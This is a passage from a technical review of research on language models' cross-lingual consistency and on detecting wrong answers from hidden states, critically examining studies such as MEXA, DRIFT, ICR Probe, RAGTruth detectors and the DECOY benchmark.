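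If such questions are as well aligned as the rest, including them makes the differences in the table smaller than the true ones. But difficult questions may also have less similar hidden states, perhaps because their passages are longer or more technical. Difficulty alone would then produce the association. The draft lists difficulty, length and subject among the factors it doesn't adjust for.

The same data could settle much of the matter. Belebele has the same questions in every language, so researchers could hold difficulty fixed by comparing translations of each question. They could then test whether the model fails more often in the languages where that question is misaligned, after adjusting for the model's average accuracy in each language.

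Translation quality could also explain a link between alignment and accuracy, because a poor Thai version of a question could lower both its alignment and its chance of a correct answer. Ravisankar and colleagues note that parallel test sets may contain translation artefacts. Bilingual annotators could rate the translations so that the analysis could exclude the poor ones.

The model's ability to translate a text is another competing explanation. In the draft, the model translated Belebele passages, and COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, scored the results. Aligned passages got better translations in 75 of 81 languages when the model translated out of English, and in 68 of 81 when it translated into English. Alignment may therefore reflect how well the model handles a particular text in a particular language. Translation quality can be measured from the model's outputs, so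 a useful control would test whether alignment still predicts errors after accounting for translation quality.

### Copying the English state into the failed run

Ravisankar and colleagues also used activation patching on the failures of Llama 3.1 8B. For example, the correct option for one Belebele question about fencing is D. If the model chose D in English but a different letter in French, the researchers would copy the hidden state from the English run into the French run and check whether D then had the highest logit among the four letters. They did this one layer at a time, at either the last token of the prompt or the one before it. These positions were comparable across languages because the prompt format and option letters were the same.

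A copied state might correct the answer simply because it already contains the letter D, as it almost certainly does at the last layer. As a control, the researchers copied states from unrelated English questions whose correct answer was the same letter. If those states correct the French answer just as often, the English state may be supplying only the letter. The control also accounts for corrections caused by disruption alone, since any disturbance that makes the model switch its choice in a two-option question counts as a correction.

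The states from the matching English questions consistently corrected more answers than the control states did, and the advantage was concentrated in certain middle layers. At those layers, the English state therefore contained something specific to the question that helped the model answer it in another language. Differences in question difficulty can't explain the result, because the matched and control states were inserted into the same failed runs. This test is also better controlled than Liu and Chu's patching, which didn't include an unrelated source for comparison.

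Ravisankar and colleagues conclude that misalignment causes the failures, but their experiment supports a weaker claim because the copied state always comes from an English run that reached the right answer. By the middle layers, that state may already represent the content of the answer (here, that fencing is a duel), even if it doesn't yet represent the letter. The control rules out copying of the letter but not of the content. If the patch does supply the content, it would probably fix the error even if misalignment between the two passages' representations hadn't caused it.

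Copying a state from another language in which the model also answered correctly could help distinguish these explanations. If a Spanish state corrects the French answer as often as the English one does, the correction doesn't depend on similarity to English in particular. Another test is to compare failures that DALI classes as aligned with those it classes as misaligned. If misalignment causes the failures, the patch should help the misaligned ones more. The study measures success by the average logits, the share of answers corrected and the advantage over the control, none of which compares these groups. The alignment scores and the patched states also come from different text. The scores use a premise with a single ending, while the patching uses a full multiple-choice prompt.

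### Correlations across languages

The link looks far stronger across whole languages than within one. Kargaran, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) designed *MEXA* to estimate how well a model trained mostly on English will perform in other languages. It takes a fixed set of sentences with their translations and calculates the share of sentences whose hidden state is closer to that of their own translation than to that of any other sentence. Combining this share with the model's English score on a task gives an estimate of its score in the other language. Ravisankar and colleagues report a strong positive correlation between a language's MEXA score and the model's accuracy in that language.

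In their own draft, they found the same with DALI. Across 81 languages on Belebele, the share of aligned questions correlated with accuracy at 0.84, or 0.70 for the strict version. Yet within single languages, the difference between successes and failures on Belebele averages only about 5 points in the table above.

Part of this gap is statistical, because a yes-or-no score on one question is noisy and averaging over 900 questions removes most of the noise. But languages also differ in ways that affect both alignment and accuracy, especially in how much of the model's training data is in each language. The draft suggests that script and tokenization may contribute. The correlation of 0.84 across languages can help decide which languages need more testing, but it can't show which Thai answers are more likely to be wrong.

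Lim and colleagues also used the logit lens to compare, at each layer, the probability of the answer options in the language of the question with that of the same options in English. In the middle layers, the English options were more probable in the smaller models they tested, while the options in the language of the question tended to be more probable in larger models, such as Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 2.5 32B.

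They then correlated this leaning with how similarly a model ranked the answer options in different languages. A negative correlation means that the model was less consistent in languages where it leaned away from English. These are the results for the Qwen 2.5 models:

| Model | Belebele (122 languages) | mMMLU (15 languages) | mHellaSwag (10 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
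| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.0 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that models answer less consistently and less accurately when they rely on language-specific processing. The correlation is weakest on Belebele, which has by far the most languages, and there it disappears in the largest model. The strongest correlations come from a set with only ten languages, the only one of the three translated by machine rather than by people. Since the sets differ in questions, languages and translation method, it's hard to tell which accounts for the difference in correlation. Larger models also rely less on English and are more accurate, so language-specific processing can't be harmful in itself. Lim and colleagues suggest that larger models have enough capacity to store and retrieve knowledge separately in each language.

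The correlations also depend on the logit lens, which measures the probability of written tokens. The same answer takes many more tokens in some scripts than in others, so the lens may favour some languages. Lim and colleagues adjusted for length, but this may remove only part of the effect. They also steered the hidden states towards English, an experiment discussed later with the other interventions.

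### Alignment of names in single facts

*On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined both language pairs and single facts. The study tested 12 models on 2,619 facts, such as the capital of France, in 17 languages. It also asked each model to translate the names in each fact, and used the model's ability to do so as a measure of alignment. This measure uses only outputs, so it isn't evidence about activation distance, but it shows how different claims about language pairs and claims about single facts can be.

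Across the 136 language pairs, the ability to translate the subject of a fact (France) correlated with consistency at above 0.7 in every model. Consistency here means answering correctly in both languages, so it measures accuracy as well as agreement. The ability to translate the answer (Paris) correlated with consistency at above 0.5, partly because both tasks require the model to write "Paris" correctly in the target language.

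For single facts, they counted a fact as aligned between two languages if the model could translate either of its names in either direction. When the model could translate neither, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time. They conclude that alignment is almost a precondition for consistency. This may be right, but misaligned facts are too rare to explain most failures in the better models. Llama 3.1 8B failed to answer correctly in both languages in about 142,000 of 356,184 cases, and only about 2,000 cases were misaligned, so misalignment could account for at most 1 or 2% of its failures. For OLMo 2 1B, which was trained mainly on English, the maximum is 46%.

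Adding the English name to the question helped much more than one would expect from these figures. For example, when the prompt included "France" in brackets after the Japanese name, the model had less need to recognise the Japanese. Among facts that a model got right in at least one of two languages, the share it got right in both rose from 74% to 82% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 39% to 55% for OLMo 2 13B. Perhaps a model can translate a name when asked but fail to use that knowledge when answering a question, which the alignment test would miss. Or the English name may give the model a second way to find the fact. Replacing the original name with the English one helped less, and it slightly lowered consistency in OLMo 2 1B.

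Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, avoid full translations because a model's biases towards particular languages can distort the comparison. They take an English sentence such as "Paris is the capital of" and replace only "Paris" with its name in another language, so a poor translation can affect just the name. They then compare the model's predictions for the two versions and use CKA to measure how similar its hidden states are.

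Names from languages less like English, such as Arabic and Tamil, generally gave both less similar hidden states and less consistent predictions. But the two measures changed differently across layers. In Ai and colleagues' smaller Llama model, hidden-state similarity stayed fairly stable, while the consistency of the predictions read from each layer fell for the less similar languages. They suggest that similar hidden states may be necessary for consistent answers but not sufficient. Because CKA compares whole batches of sentences, their results can't show whether the sentences with the least similar hidden states are the ones that get different answers.

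## Predicting errors from the hidden states of a single question

Comparing translations or rewordings requires a second version of the question, but people usually ask a question only once. Such comparisons also miss any error the model makes on both versions. A detector that uses the model's hidden states on a single question could avoid both problems if those states contain information about whether the answer will be right.

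### Probes trained on graded answers

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) introduced SAPLMA, a small neural network trained to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's hidden states. Later studies often retrain SAPLMA for a different task, detecting a model's own wrong answers. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) did this for three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and SAPLMA's AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.82 on four question-answering datasets.

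In *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a larger detector, a transformer with 4 to 30 million parameters. It reads the hidden states from one middle layer and estimates the probability that the language model will answer correctly. The detector is an ordinary trained classifier and doesn't measure distances between states, although the paper's full title refers to "representational inconsistencies". GPT-4o supplied the training labels by comparing each answer with a reference answer.

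One version of the detector reads only the states at the question's tokens, so it can run before the model starts to answer. The other also reads the states at the answer's tokens. The main comparison is with semantic entropy, an output-side method that samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly they are spread over the groups. These are the AUROCs:

| Model | Method | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | MMLU-Pro | WebQuestions |
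|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | Question tokens | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| | With answer tokens | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Question tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| | With answer tokens | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Question tokens | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
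| | With answer tokens | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| | Semantic entropy | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

Using the question tokens alone, the detector beats semantic entropy in 11 of the 12 settings, and adding the answer tokens raises its AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.07. Most of the information it uses is therefore available before the model starts to answer.

These figures are slightly too favourable, because Bhatnagar and colleagues report the best layer for each setting. For example, the 0.88 for Qwen on WebQuestions is the highest score across layers 0 to 28. They also claim gains of up to 13 points over earlier methods. The 13-point gain is for Qwen on NQ-Open, where their question-only detector scored 0.83 and the question-only version of HaloScope, a detector trained on unlabelled answers, scored 0.70. HaloScope scored 0.86 there when it read the answer tokens, and the answer-token version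 of their detector improved on that by less than 3 points.

A more serious gap is that this comparison includes no baseline classifier trained on the text of the question, so it's unclear how much of the roughly 0.80 comes from recognising obscure topics.

The detector's practical benefit is hard to judge. Bhatnagar and colleagues report that Qwen's accuracy on TriviaQA rises from 85.7% to 91.6% if it declines to answer the 20% of questions that the detector rates riskiest. But its accuracy there is 56.7% according to their own label counts, so the 85.7% figure must be wrong or refer to something else.

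They expect the detector to catch errors that come from missing knowledge, but not errors that the model learned from false training data or made while reasoning. If they are right, the detector would miss many of the persistent errors that are the reason for looking at single questions.

### Scores based on spread and distance

Some methods calculate a score directly from the hidden states, without training a classifier. EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues introduced in *INSIDE* in 2024, measures how much the hidden states of repeated answers to one question differ. A model answers the question K times with random sampling, and each answer contributes one hidden state from a middle layer. Let Σ be the K × K table of dot products between these states, after subtracting from each state the average of its own entries. Then

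EigenScore = (1/K) × log det(Σ + αI)

where det is the determinant, I is the identity matrix and α is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The determinant is close to zero when the states point in nearly the same direction and grows as they spread out. Take two states of length one and ignore α. If their cosine similarity is 0.99, the determinant is 1 − 0.99² = 0.02 and the score is −1.96. If it is 0.5, the determinant is 0.75 and the score is −0.14. A higher score means less agreement, and so a greater risk of error.

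EigenScore thus measures consistency across sampled answers, as semantic entropy does, but it uses hidden states instead of text. Both methods miss errors that the model repeats every time. EigenScore also takes as much computation as sampling the answers, whose text could then be compared directly.

*REMA*, from 2025, measures distance to known good cases. It collects hidden states from correct reasoning and scores a new state by its average distance to the k nearest of them:

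d(h) = (1/k) × (‖h − c₁‖ + … + ‖h − c_k‖)

Here h is the new state and c₁ to c_k are its nearest neighbours among the correct ones. Like a probe, the method needs graded answers, which it uses to build this collection. The distance also depends on how similar the questions are, so a question on an unusual topic will be far from every stored state whether or not the model answers it correctly. Comparing d(h) with the distance to the nearest states from wrong reasoning would help, because an unusual topic should raise both.

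### Scores based on change between layers

Zhang and colleagues look at how each layer changes a hidden state. Their ICR score estimates whether the change comes mainly from attention, which brings in information from other tokens, or from the MLP.

Let Δx be the update to one token's state in a layer, and let x_j be the state at token j. The length of the update in the direction of token j is

p_j = (Δx · x_j) / ‖x_j‖

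A softmax, which exponentiates the values and rescales them to add up to one, turns these lengths into a distribution P over the tokens. Let A be the distribution of the layer's attention over the same tokens. The ICR score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two:

ICR = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(A, M), with M = (P + A)/2

where KL is the KL divergence described earlier. If P and A are both (0.9, 0.1), the score is 0. If P is (0.1, 0.9) instead, the score is 0.53 on a scale that ends at 1. A low score means that the update follows the attention, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that the layer mainly combines information from the context. They read a high score as a sign that the MLP is adding knowledge stored in the model's weights.

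A single layer's score separated wrong from right answers on HaluEval with an AUROC of up to 0.77. To use every layer, Zhang and colleagues average each layer's scores over tokens and train a classifier with fewer than 16,000 parameters on the averages. The table compares the classifier's AUROC with SAPLMA's and with that of the better of two scores based on token probabilities.

| Model | Method | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
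|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | ICR | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| | Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ICR | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| | Token probabilities | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3 8B | ICR | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| | SAPLMA | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
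| | Token probabilities | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

The ICR classifier outperforms SAPLMA in 10 of the 12 settings, even though its input is a few dozen numbers and SAPLMA's is thousands. Changes in a state across layers therefore seem to carry much of the information that a probe can extract from the state itself.

The explanation based on attention and stored knowledge has less evidence behind it. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the attention in Gemma 2 with a uniform distribution, the AUROC fell by only 0.03 to 0.06, to between 0.77 and 0.80. Most of the signal therefore comes from how evenly the update spreads over the tokens, regardless of what the model attended to.

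The comparison with token probabilities is also uneven, because the ICR classifier was trained on graded answers and the token-probability scores involve no training. LLM-Check, which uses internal signals without training, scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on the same data. Training may therefore explain as much of the advantage as access to hidden states does. A fair test would also train a classifier on information from the model's outputs.

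### Detectors that recognise the task

A trained detector can also score well by recognising the type of prompt. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this problem in RAGTruth, a popular test set in which the model must rely on material supplied in the prompt. RAGTruth combines the tasks of answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into text.

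They tested ReDeEP, which combines attention to the supplied material with a measure of how much each MLP changes the model's states (the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the states before and after it). For LLaMA-2 7B, ReDeEP's AUROC was 0.73 on the whole test set. On individual tasks, it was 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40 for data-to-text, which is below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

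The overall figure is higher than the figure for any single task because the tasks have very different error rates. About 82% of data-to-text responses in the test set contain errors, against about 34% for each of the other tasks, judging by the precision of detectors that flagged every response. With 100 responses per task, a rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else catches 82 of 151 errors (54%) and wrongly flags 18 of 149 error-free responses (12%). Its AUROC is therefore 0.5 + (0.54 − 0.12)/2 = 0.71.

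That slightly exceeds SAPLMA's 0.70 on the same test. A linear probe can identify data-to-text prompts perfectly from the hidden states, probably because these prompts contain data in a distinctive format, so any trained detector could learn to do the same. The hidden states still carry some information about errors within individual tasks, where a simple logistic regression on them reached 0.64 to 0.69.

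Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth, but the detectors performed close to chance on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.55.

The detectors in *DRIFT* transferred far better. Bhatnagar and colleagues trained a detector for Qwen2.5 7B on one dataset and tested it on the others, this time fixing the layer in advance. Most AUROCs were between 0.72 and 0.88 with question tokens, and between 0.75 and 0.93 with answer tokens. Zhang and colleagues found moderate transfer, with AUROCs of at least 0.66 on new datasets and an average drop of 8.6%.

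These results may be less contradictory than they look, because the studies test for different kinds of error. All four datasets in *DRIFT* require the model to answer from memory, and three of them contain short factual questions. A detector that has learned to recognise unfamiliar subjects on TriviaQA can use the same signal on NQ-Open and WebQuestions. That signal would be little help in detecting whether a summary misstates its source document.

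The studies also used different models and detectors. The RAGTruth detectors' accuracy had less room to fall, since they were not very accurate on individual tasks even before the transfer. No experiment varies these factors one at a time. Training the *DRIFT* detector on TriviaQA and testing it on each RAGTruth task separately would be a good start.

Good transfer to new datasets also doesn't show that hidden states are needed. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) cites Orgad and colleagues, who found that hidden-state probes generalised to new datasets only slightly better than a baseline built on the model's output scores.

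### Recalling a fact and getting it right

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether familiarity with the subject explains what detectors find. They gave LLaMA-3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 prompts about a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth, such as "The name of the father of … is".

They then split the wrong answers into two classes by how strongly each depended on the model's processing of the person's name. They blocked attention from later tokens to the name and measured how much the output probabilities changed. If the change exceeded the average for right answers, they called the error associated. Their example is a model's answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city closely linked to him. They called the remaining errors unassociated. These are closer to blind guesses about people who hardly appear in the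 model's training data.

They trained separate classifiers to distinguish each class of error from right answers. The results for LLaMA-3 8B were:

| What the detector uses | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Hidden states at the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Attention to the person's name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
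| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.87 | 0.48 |

Cheang and colleagues report a range of 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors, but that range includes two predictors that don't use the model's internal states. The probes on internal states scored 0.58 to 0.69.

Page views predict unassociated errors almost as well as the hidden states do, although they contain no information about the model. This fits the idea that detectors mostly recognise obscure subjects, which could explain why they transfer well between sets of factual questions. A test set with many obscure people can therefore make a detector look better than it would be in practice. Associated errors made up 16% of LLaMA's errors overall, but about 29% of its errors on the most popular third of subjects, assuming the three popularity groups are equal in size.

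Distances show the same pattern. At layer 25 of LLaMA, the states for unassociated errors had an average cosine similarity to one another of about 0.5, compared with about 0.2 for right answers and for associated errors. The silhouette coefficient, which is near 1 for well-separated groups and near 0 for overlapping ones, was 0.40 between unassociated errors and right answers but 0.002 between associated errors and right answers. A nearest-neighbour distance like *REMA*'s would probably miss most associated errors, because their states lie among those of right answers.

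Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether the answer is true. This conclusion follows partly from how they defined the classes. They classed an error as "associated" if it depended on the name at least as strongly as the average right answer does, so these errors had to resemble right answers in at least that respect. Their measurements of the hidden states are more independent evidence, but not fully independent, because the strength of that dependence also affects the states.

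Hidden states still predict associated errors better than chance, at 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72). Their advantage over token probability, which scores 0.49, is also largest on these errors. Differences between the four types of question may explain some of this. If the model makes more associated errors about mothers than about birth dates, a probe can score higher by detecting the type of question from the hidden state. Repeating the test within each type would show whether this happens. Agreement between five sampled answers also reached 0.62 on associated errors, so the advantage of hidden states over output-side information as a whole is smaller than it appears from the table.

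### A probe that fails on rewordings

A probe that detects errors rather than the form of a question should still work when the question is reworded. Zolfaghari (2026) reports in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* that a different sort of probe failed badly when questions were reworded.

Zolfaghari fine-tuned two copies of each of five models, one on correct answers to TruthfulQA questions and the other on plausible wrong answers. Zolfaghari then used a linear probe to identify which copy had produced a given set of hidden states. The AUROC was at least 0.9997 for every model. On reworded versions of the questions, with 106 at each of three levels of rewording, the AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59.

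This is weak evidence about error detection, because the probe distinguishes two models rather than one model's right and wrong answers. As a control, Zolfaghari fine-tuned two further copies on random subsets of data unrelated to right and wrong answers, and a probe could tell those apart too, with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Fine-tuning therefore leaves a detectable trace whatever the training data. The direction that separated these two copies was largely different from the one that separated the honest and dishonest copies, so this trace may not explain the original result, but the control shows that a probe can easily reach a near-perfect score on such a task.

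Even before fine-tuning, the models' best layers gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84. Each comparison involved only one model, so the difference must have come from the texts, which contained right answers in one group and wrong answers in the other.

Zolfaghari attributes the drop to surface wording. But the same kind of probe scored 0.99 or more on MMLU questions for four of the five models, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation because MMLU questions differ from the training questions far more than rewordings do. Perhaps the rewording test differed from the MMLU test in some other way, such as whether the text included an answer. The relevant experiment for error detection would train a probe on one model's graded answers and test it on the model's graded answers to reworded versions of the questions.

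### What hidden states add to the output

Most comparisons so far are between a detector that uses hidden states and one simple score based on the model's output. Li and colleagues asked how much hidden states add once a detector uses everything else. They tested Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. One consists of about 1,750 multiple-choice questions. In the other, the model must give the catalogue identifier of an attack technique or software weakness from its name and description.

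Their baseline has five blocks of output-side information:

- the answer itself, as an option letter or an identifier
- surface features, such as length and format
- the text of the answer
- token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples, plus the model's stated confidence on the identifier task
- the prompt

Li and colleagues combine the five blocks by stacking. They first fit a separate logistic regression on each block to predict errors, which gives every answer five scores. Another logistic regression then weights these scores. If it were fitted on scores for answers that were also used to fit the first stage, it would give too much weight to the most overfitted block. To avoid this, they split the training data into three parts and score each part with models fitted on the other two. They measure the final AUROC on test answers that neither stage has used, and keep all responses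 to the same prompt together in either the training or the test data.

To test hidden states, they add a sixth score, from a logistic regression on the hidden state at a layer chosen in advance, 70% of the way through the model. Everything else stays the same, so any change in AUROC must come from that score. The results were:

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
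| Qwen, identifiers | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama, identifiers | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

All four gains are statistically significant. On the multiple-choice questions, hidden states alone predict errors better than the whole baseline does. But adding them to the baseline raises the AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.06, so most of the information they contain about errors is already in the output.

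The paper's abstract gives gains of about 0.004 and 0.039. The second figure isn't in the table because it comes from a further test with Llama. Qwen usually replies with just a letter, but Llama's typical reply is 886 characters long, and the original baseline included only the text of the option Llama chose. When Li and colleagues added the full reply, the baseline rose to 0.7689 and the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. The 0.004 matches Llama's gain on identifiers. Qwen reached a similar gain (0.0043) only after they changed how they extracted the hidden states.

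The abstract thus leaves out the main results for Qwen, 0.0016 and 0.0289, which come from the analyses that Li and colleagues had planned as confirmatory before they looked at the labels. The abstract's figure for multiple choice is fairer to the output side than Llama's original 0.0596, but both of its figures are somewhat high as a summary of the study.

The identifier task leaves little room for improvement because it counts a response as wrong only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist in the catalogue. CWE-79, the real identifier for cross-site scripting, counts as correct even if the prompt described some other weakness. The label therefore depends only on the identifier, and a classifier can learn from the training data which identifiers are real.

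Splitting the data by prompt doesn't prevent this, since different prompts often produce the same identifier. When Li and colleagues turned each identifier into a short statement, 93–94% of the statements in the test data also appeared in the training data. For Qwen, a classifier given only the identifiers has an AUROC of 0.9826, which is higher than the hidden-state probe's 0.94.

Shared prompts and identifiers linked 99% of the responses into one group, so the detectors couldn't be tested on entirely new identifiers. The closest substitute was to divide the identifiers into five sets and hold out one set at a time. This lowered the baseline to 0.81 and raised the gain to 0.0285, about the same gain as on the multiple-choice questions. This test also redefined the labels and hidden states, so its result doesn't directly correct the earlier gain of 0.0016, but it suggests that memorised identifiers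 had made the contribution look smaller than it was.

The gains also look more alike when measured as a share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score. On identifiers, Qwen's baseline is 0.0111 short of 1, and hidden states close 14% of that gap, the same share as for Llama. On multiple choice, they close 16% of the gap for Qwen and 17% for Llama when its baseline includes the full reply. Four numbers are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest that the tenfold difference between tasks reported in the abstract mostly reflects how good the baselines were.

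A weak baseline can make hidden states look much more useful than they are. When Li and colleagues removed the features based on token probabilities and repeated samples, Qwen's multiple-choice baseline fell to 0.57, and the gain from adding hidden states rose from 0.03 to 0.26, even though the combined detector's score fell from 0.85 to 0.83. A study that compared its probe only with a baseline using the text of the question and answer would have reported the larger gain.

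Even the full baseline could be stronger. For Qwen's multiple-choice answers, the block with token probabilities and repeated samples scored 0.8256 by itself, slightly more than all five blocks together, so the gain over that block is 0.023. The text blocks use only TF-IDF, and the baseline doesn't include semantic entropy. A good sentence encoder might reduce the gain further. However, a detector that combined several layers might extract more from the hidden states than the current score, which uses one layer and a linear classifier. The three-layer neural network modelled on SAPLMA did not extract more, adding only 0.0045 on Qwen's multiple-choice questions, though Li and colleagues trained it for a limited time.

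## A probe for unstable confidence on prompts that differ in one irrelevant detail

When Li and colleagues predicted errors, hidden states added only a little to the information already in the output. *Confidence Without Cause* makes a similar comparison for predicting whether a model becomes less confident in the correct answer when an irrelevant detail of the question changes. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar built the DECOY benchmark for this, which combines paired inputs, a probe and an unusually full set of controls.

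One DECOY question asks for the kinetic energy of a 2.0 kg object moving at 6.0 m/s, and mentions that the laboratory has a floor area of 10 m². Three other versions give the floor area as 20, 40 and 80 m². Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answers 36.0 J for all four versions, but the log-probability of that answer is 1.03 nats lower at 80 m² than at 10 m², which means its probability is about 64% lower.

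### The certificate and the label

DECOY contains 155 families of four prompts like these. Each family starts from a formula, which a computer algebra program solves for the answer. The program then lists the remaining variables, which for kinetic energy are mass and speed. DECOY includes the family only if the changing detail, called the cue, is not on the list. The program also checks that the formula gives the stated answer.

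This certificate is stronger than the language-model judgements that other studies use to check that an edit preserves the answer, but it covers only the formula, not the wording. Mishra and colleagues have not yet had people check that each cue also reads as irrelevant, though they plan to.

There are three types of cue. The table gives the results for Qwen:

| Cue | Example | Families | Sensitive | Mean drop (nats) |
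|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: irrelevant quantity | floor area in an energy question | 35 | 34% | 0.5 |
| B: irrelevant quantity in the answer's units | a separate machine's torque in a torque question | 100 | 53% | 1.3 |
| C: same quantity in other units | 200 W written as 0.2 kW | 5 | 100% | 9.0 |

For type C the cue is part of the formula, so the program checks that the conversion is exact instead.

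To label a family, the researchers feed the model the correct answer after each version of the prompt and record its log-probability. The family's sensitivity is the largest drop from the first version to any other:

S = max over j of [log p(answer | version 1) − log p(answer | version j)]

A family counts as sensitive if S is at least 0.5 nats, meaning the probability falls by a factor of at least 1.65. The researchers fixed this threshold after a 30-family pilot and before training any probe.

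Qwen was sensitive on 70 of 140 families (50.0%) and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 32 (22.9%). Qwen was also sensitive on 25 of Llama's 32 families, compared with the 16 expected by chance. The problems themselves therefore matter a good deal, although the researchers treat the overlap as small and conclude that sensitivity depends on the pairing of model and problem.

Irrelevant text also affects much newer models. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of made-up words before benchmark questions. GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of four benchmarks. But on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions, its accuracy fell by an average of 10 points after a correction for random sampling. The accuracy changes on individual MMLU-Pro questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between pairs of the eight models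 tested, so these effects were far more specific to each model than DECOY's seem to be.

### What a fall in confidence can mean

The kinetic-energy family is sensitive although every answer is right. In another family, every answer is wrong. It asks for a torque of 6.928 N·m and mentions the torque of a separate machine:

| Separate torque | Qwen's answer | Log-probability of 6.928 | Llama's answer | Log-probability of 6.928 |
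|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 (first version) | 13.86 | −45.5 | 8 | −32.9 |
| 6.9 | 6.84 | −55.6 | 8 | −34.9 |
| 10.0 | 8.0 | −45.0 | 8 | −32.2 |
| 14.0 | 8.0 | −46.5 | 8.0 | −33.1 |

Qwen's largest drop is 10.0 nats, in the version that mentions 6.9, but that version also produced Qwen's most accurate answer, 6.84. Llama's drop is 2.0 nats, so the prompt family counts as sensitive for Llama too, although Llama's answer never changes.

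A log-probability of −45.5 corresponds to a probability of about 2 in 10²⁰, so this drop is between two probabilities of an answer that Qwen would practically never give. Formatting may explain some of the low probability, because the unit is written as N\*m in the scored answer and Qwen writes N.m. The label is therefore hard to interpret as confidence when the model is very unlikely to give the correct answer.

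Type C has a different problem. In one family, the first version gives a meter reading of 200 W and requests the power in watts, so it already contains the answer. The other versions require a conversion, so a model could reasonably be less confident on them.

Copying may explain some of the largest drops. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models give a higher probability to any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one. If the prompt mentions 6.9, a model may give a higher probability to ending the answer after "6.9", which would make the remaining digits of 6.928 less likely. The log-probabilities of the individual tokens would show whether this happens. But near matches explain little of the overall variation. Across 100 families, the closeness of the irrelevant number to the answer had a correlation of only 0.074 with the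 size of the drop.

### The probe and its competitors

The main probe is a logistic regression on Qwen's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. The researchers tested it on 135 families, 70 of them sensitive, after removing five stable families whose answers they couldn't parse. They trained the probe on 134 families, scored the remaining one, and repeated this for every family, so versions of one problem never appeared in both the training and test data.

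| Predictor | AUROC for sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Probe trained to predict correct answers | 0.766 |
| Main probe, layer 18 | 0.760 |
| Output entropy | 0.727 |
| Nine output and text features combined | 0.705 |
| Comparing the outputs for two versions | 0.668 |
| Words of the prompt (TF-IDF) | 0.651 |
| Text of the model's reasoning | 0.599 |
| Input embedding | 0.567 |
| Agreement between sampled answers | 0.537 |
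| Judgement by a language model | 0.480 |

The main probe's 95% interval runs from 0.675 to 0.838. A probe that reads just one version scored 0.747, so most of the signal is available without the other three. This second probe's interval, 0.70 to 0.79, is probably too narrow. It is about half as wide as the main probe's, as expected if the researchers had treated the four prompts in each family as independent.

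The probe's lead over TF-IDF is reasonable evidence that the probe uses more than the words of the prompt. The comparison with input embeddings is much weaker evidence, because the researchers used only the last token's embedding, not an average over the whole prompt.

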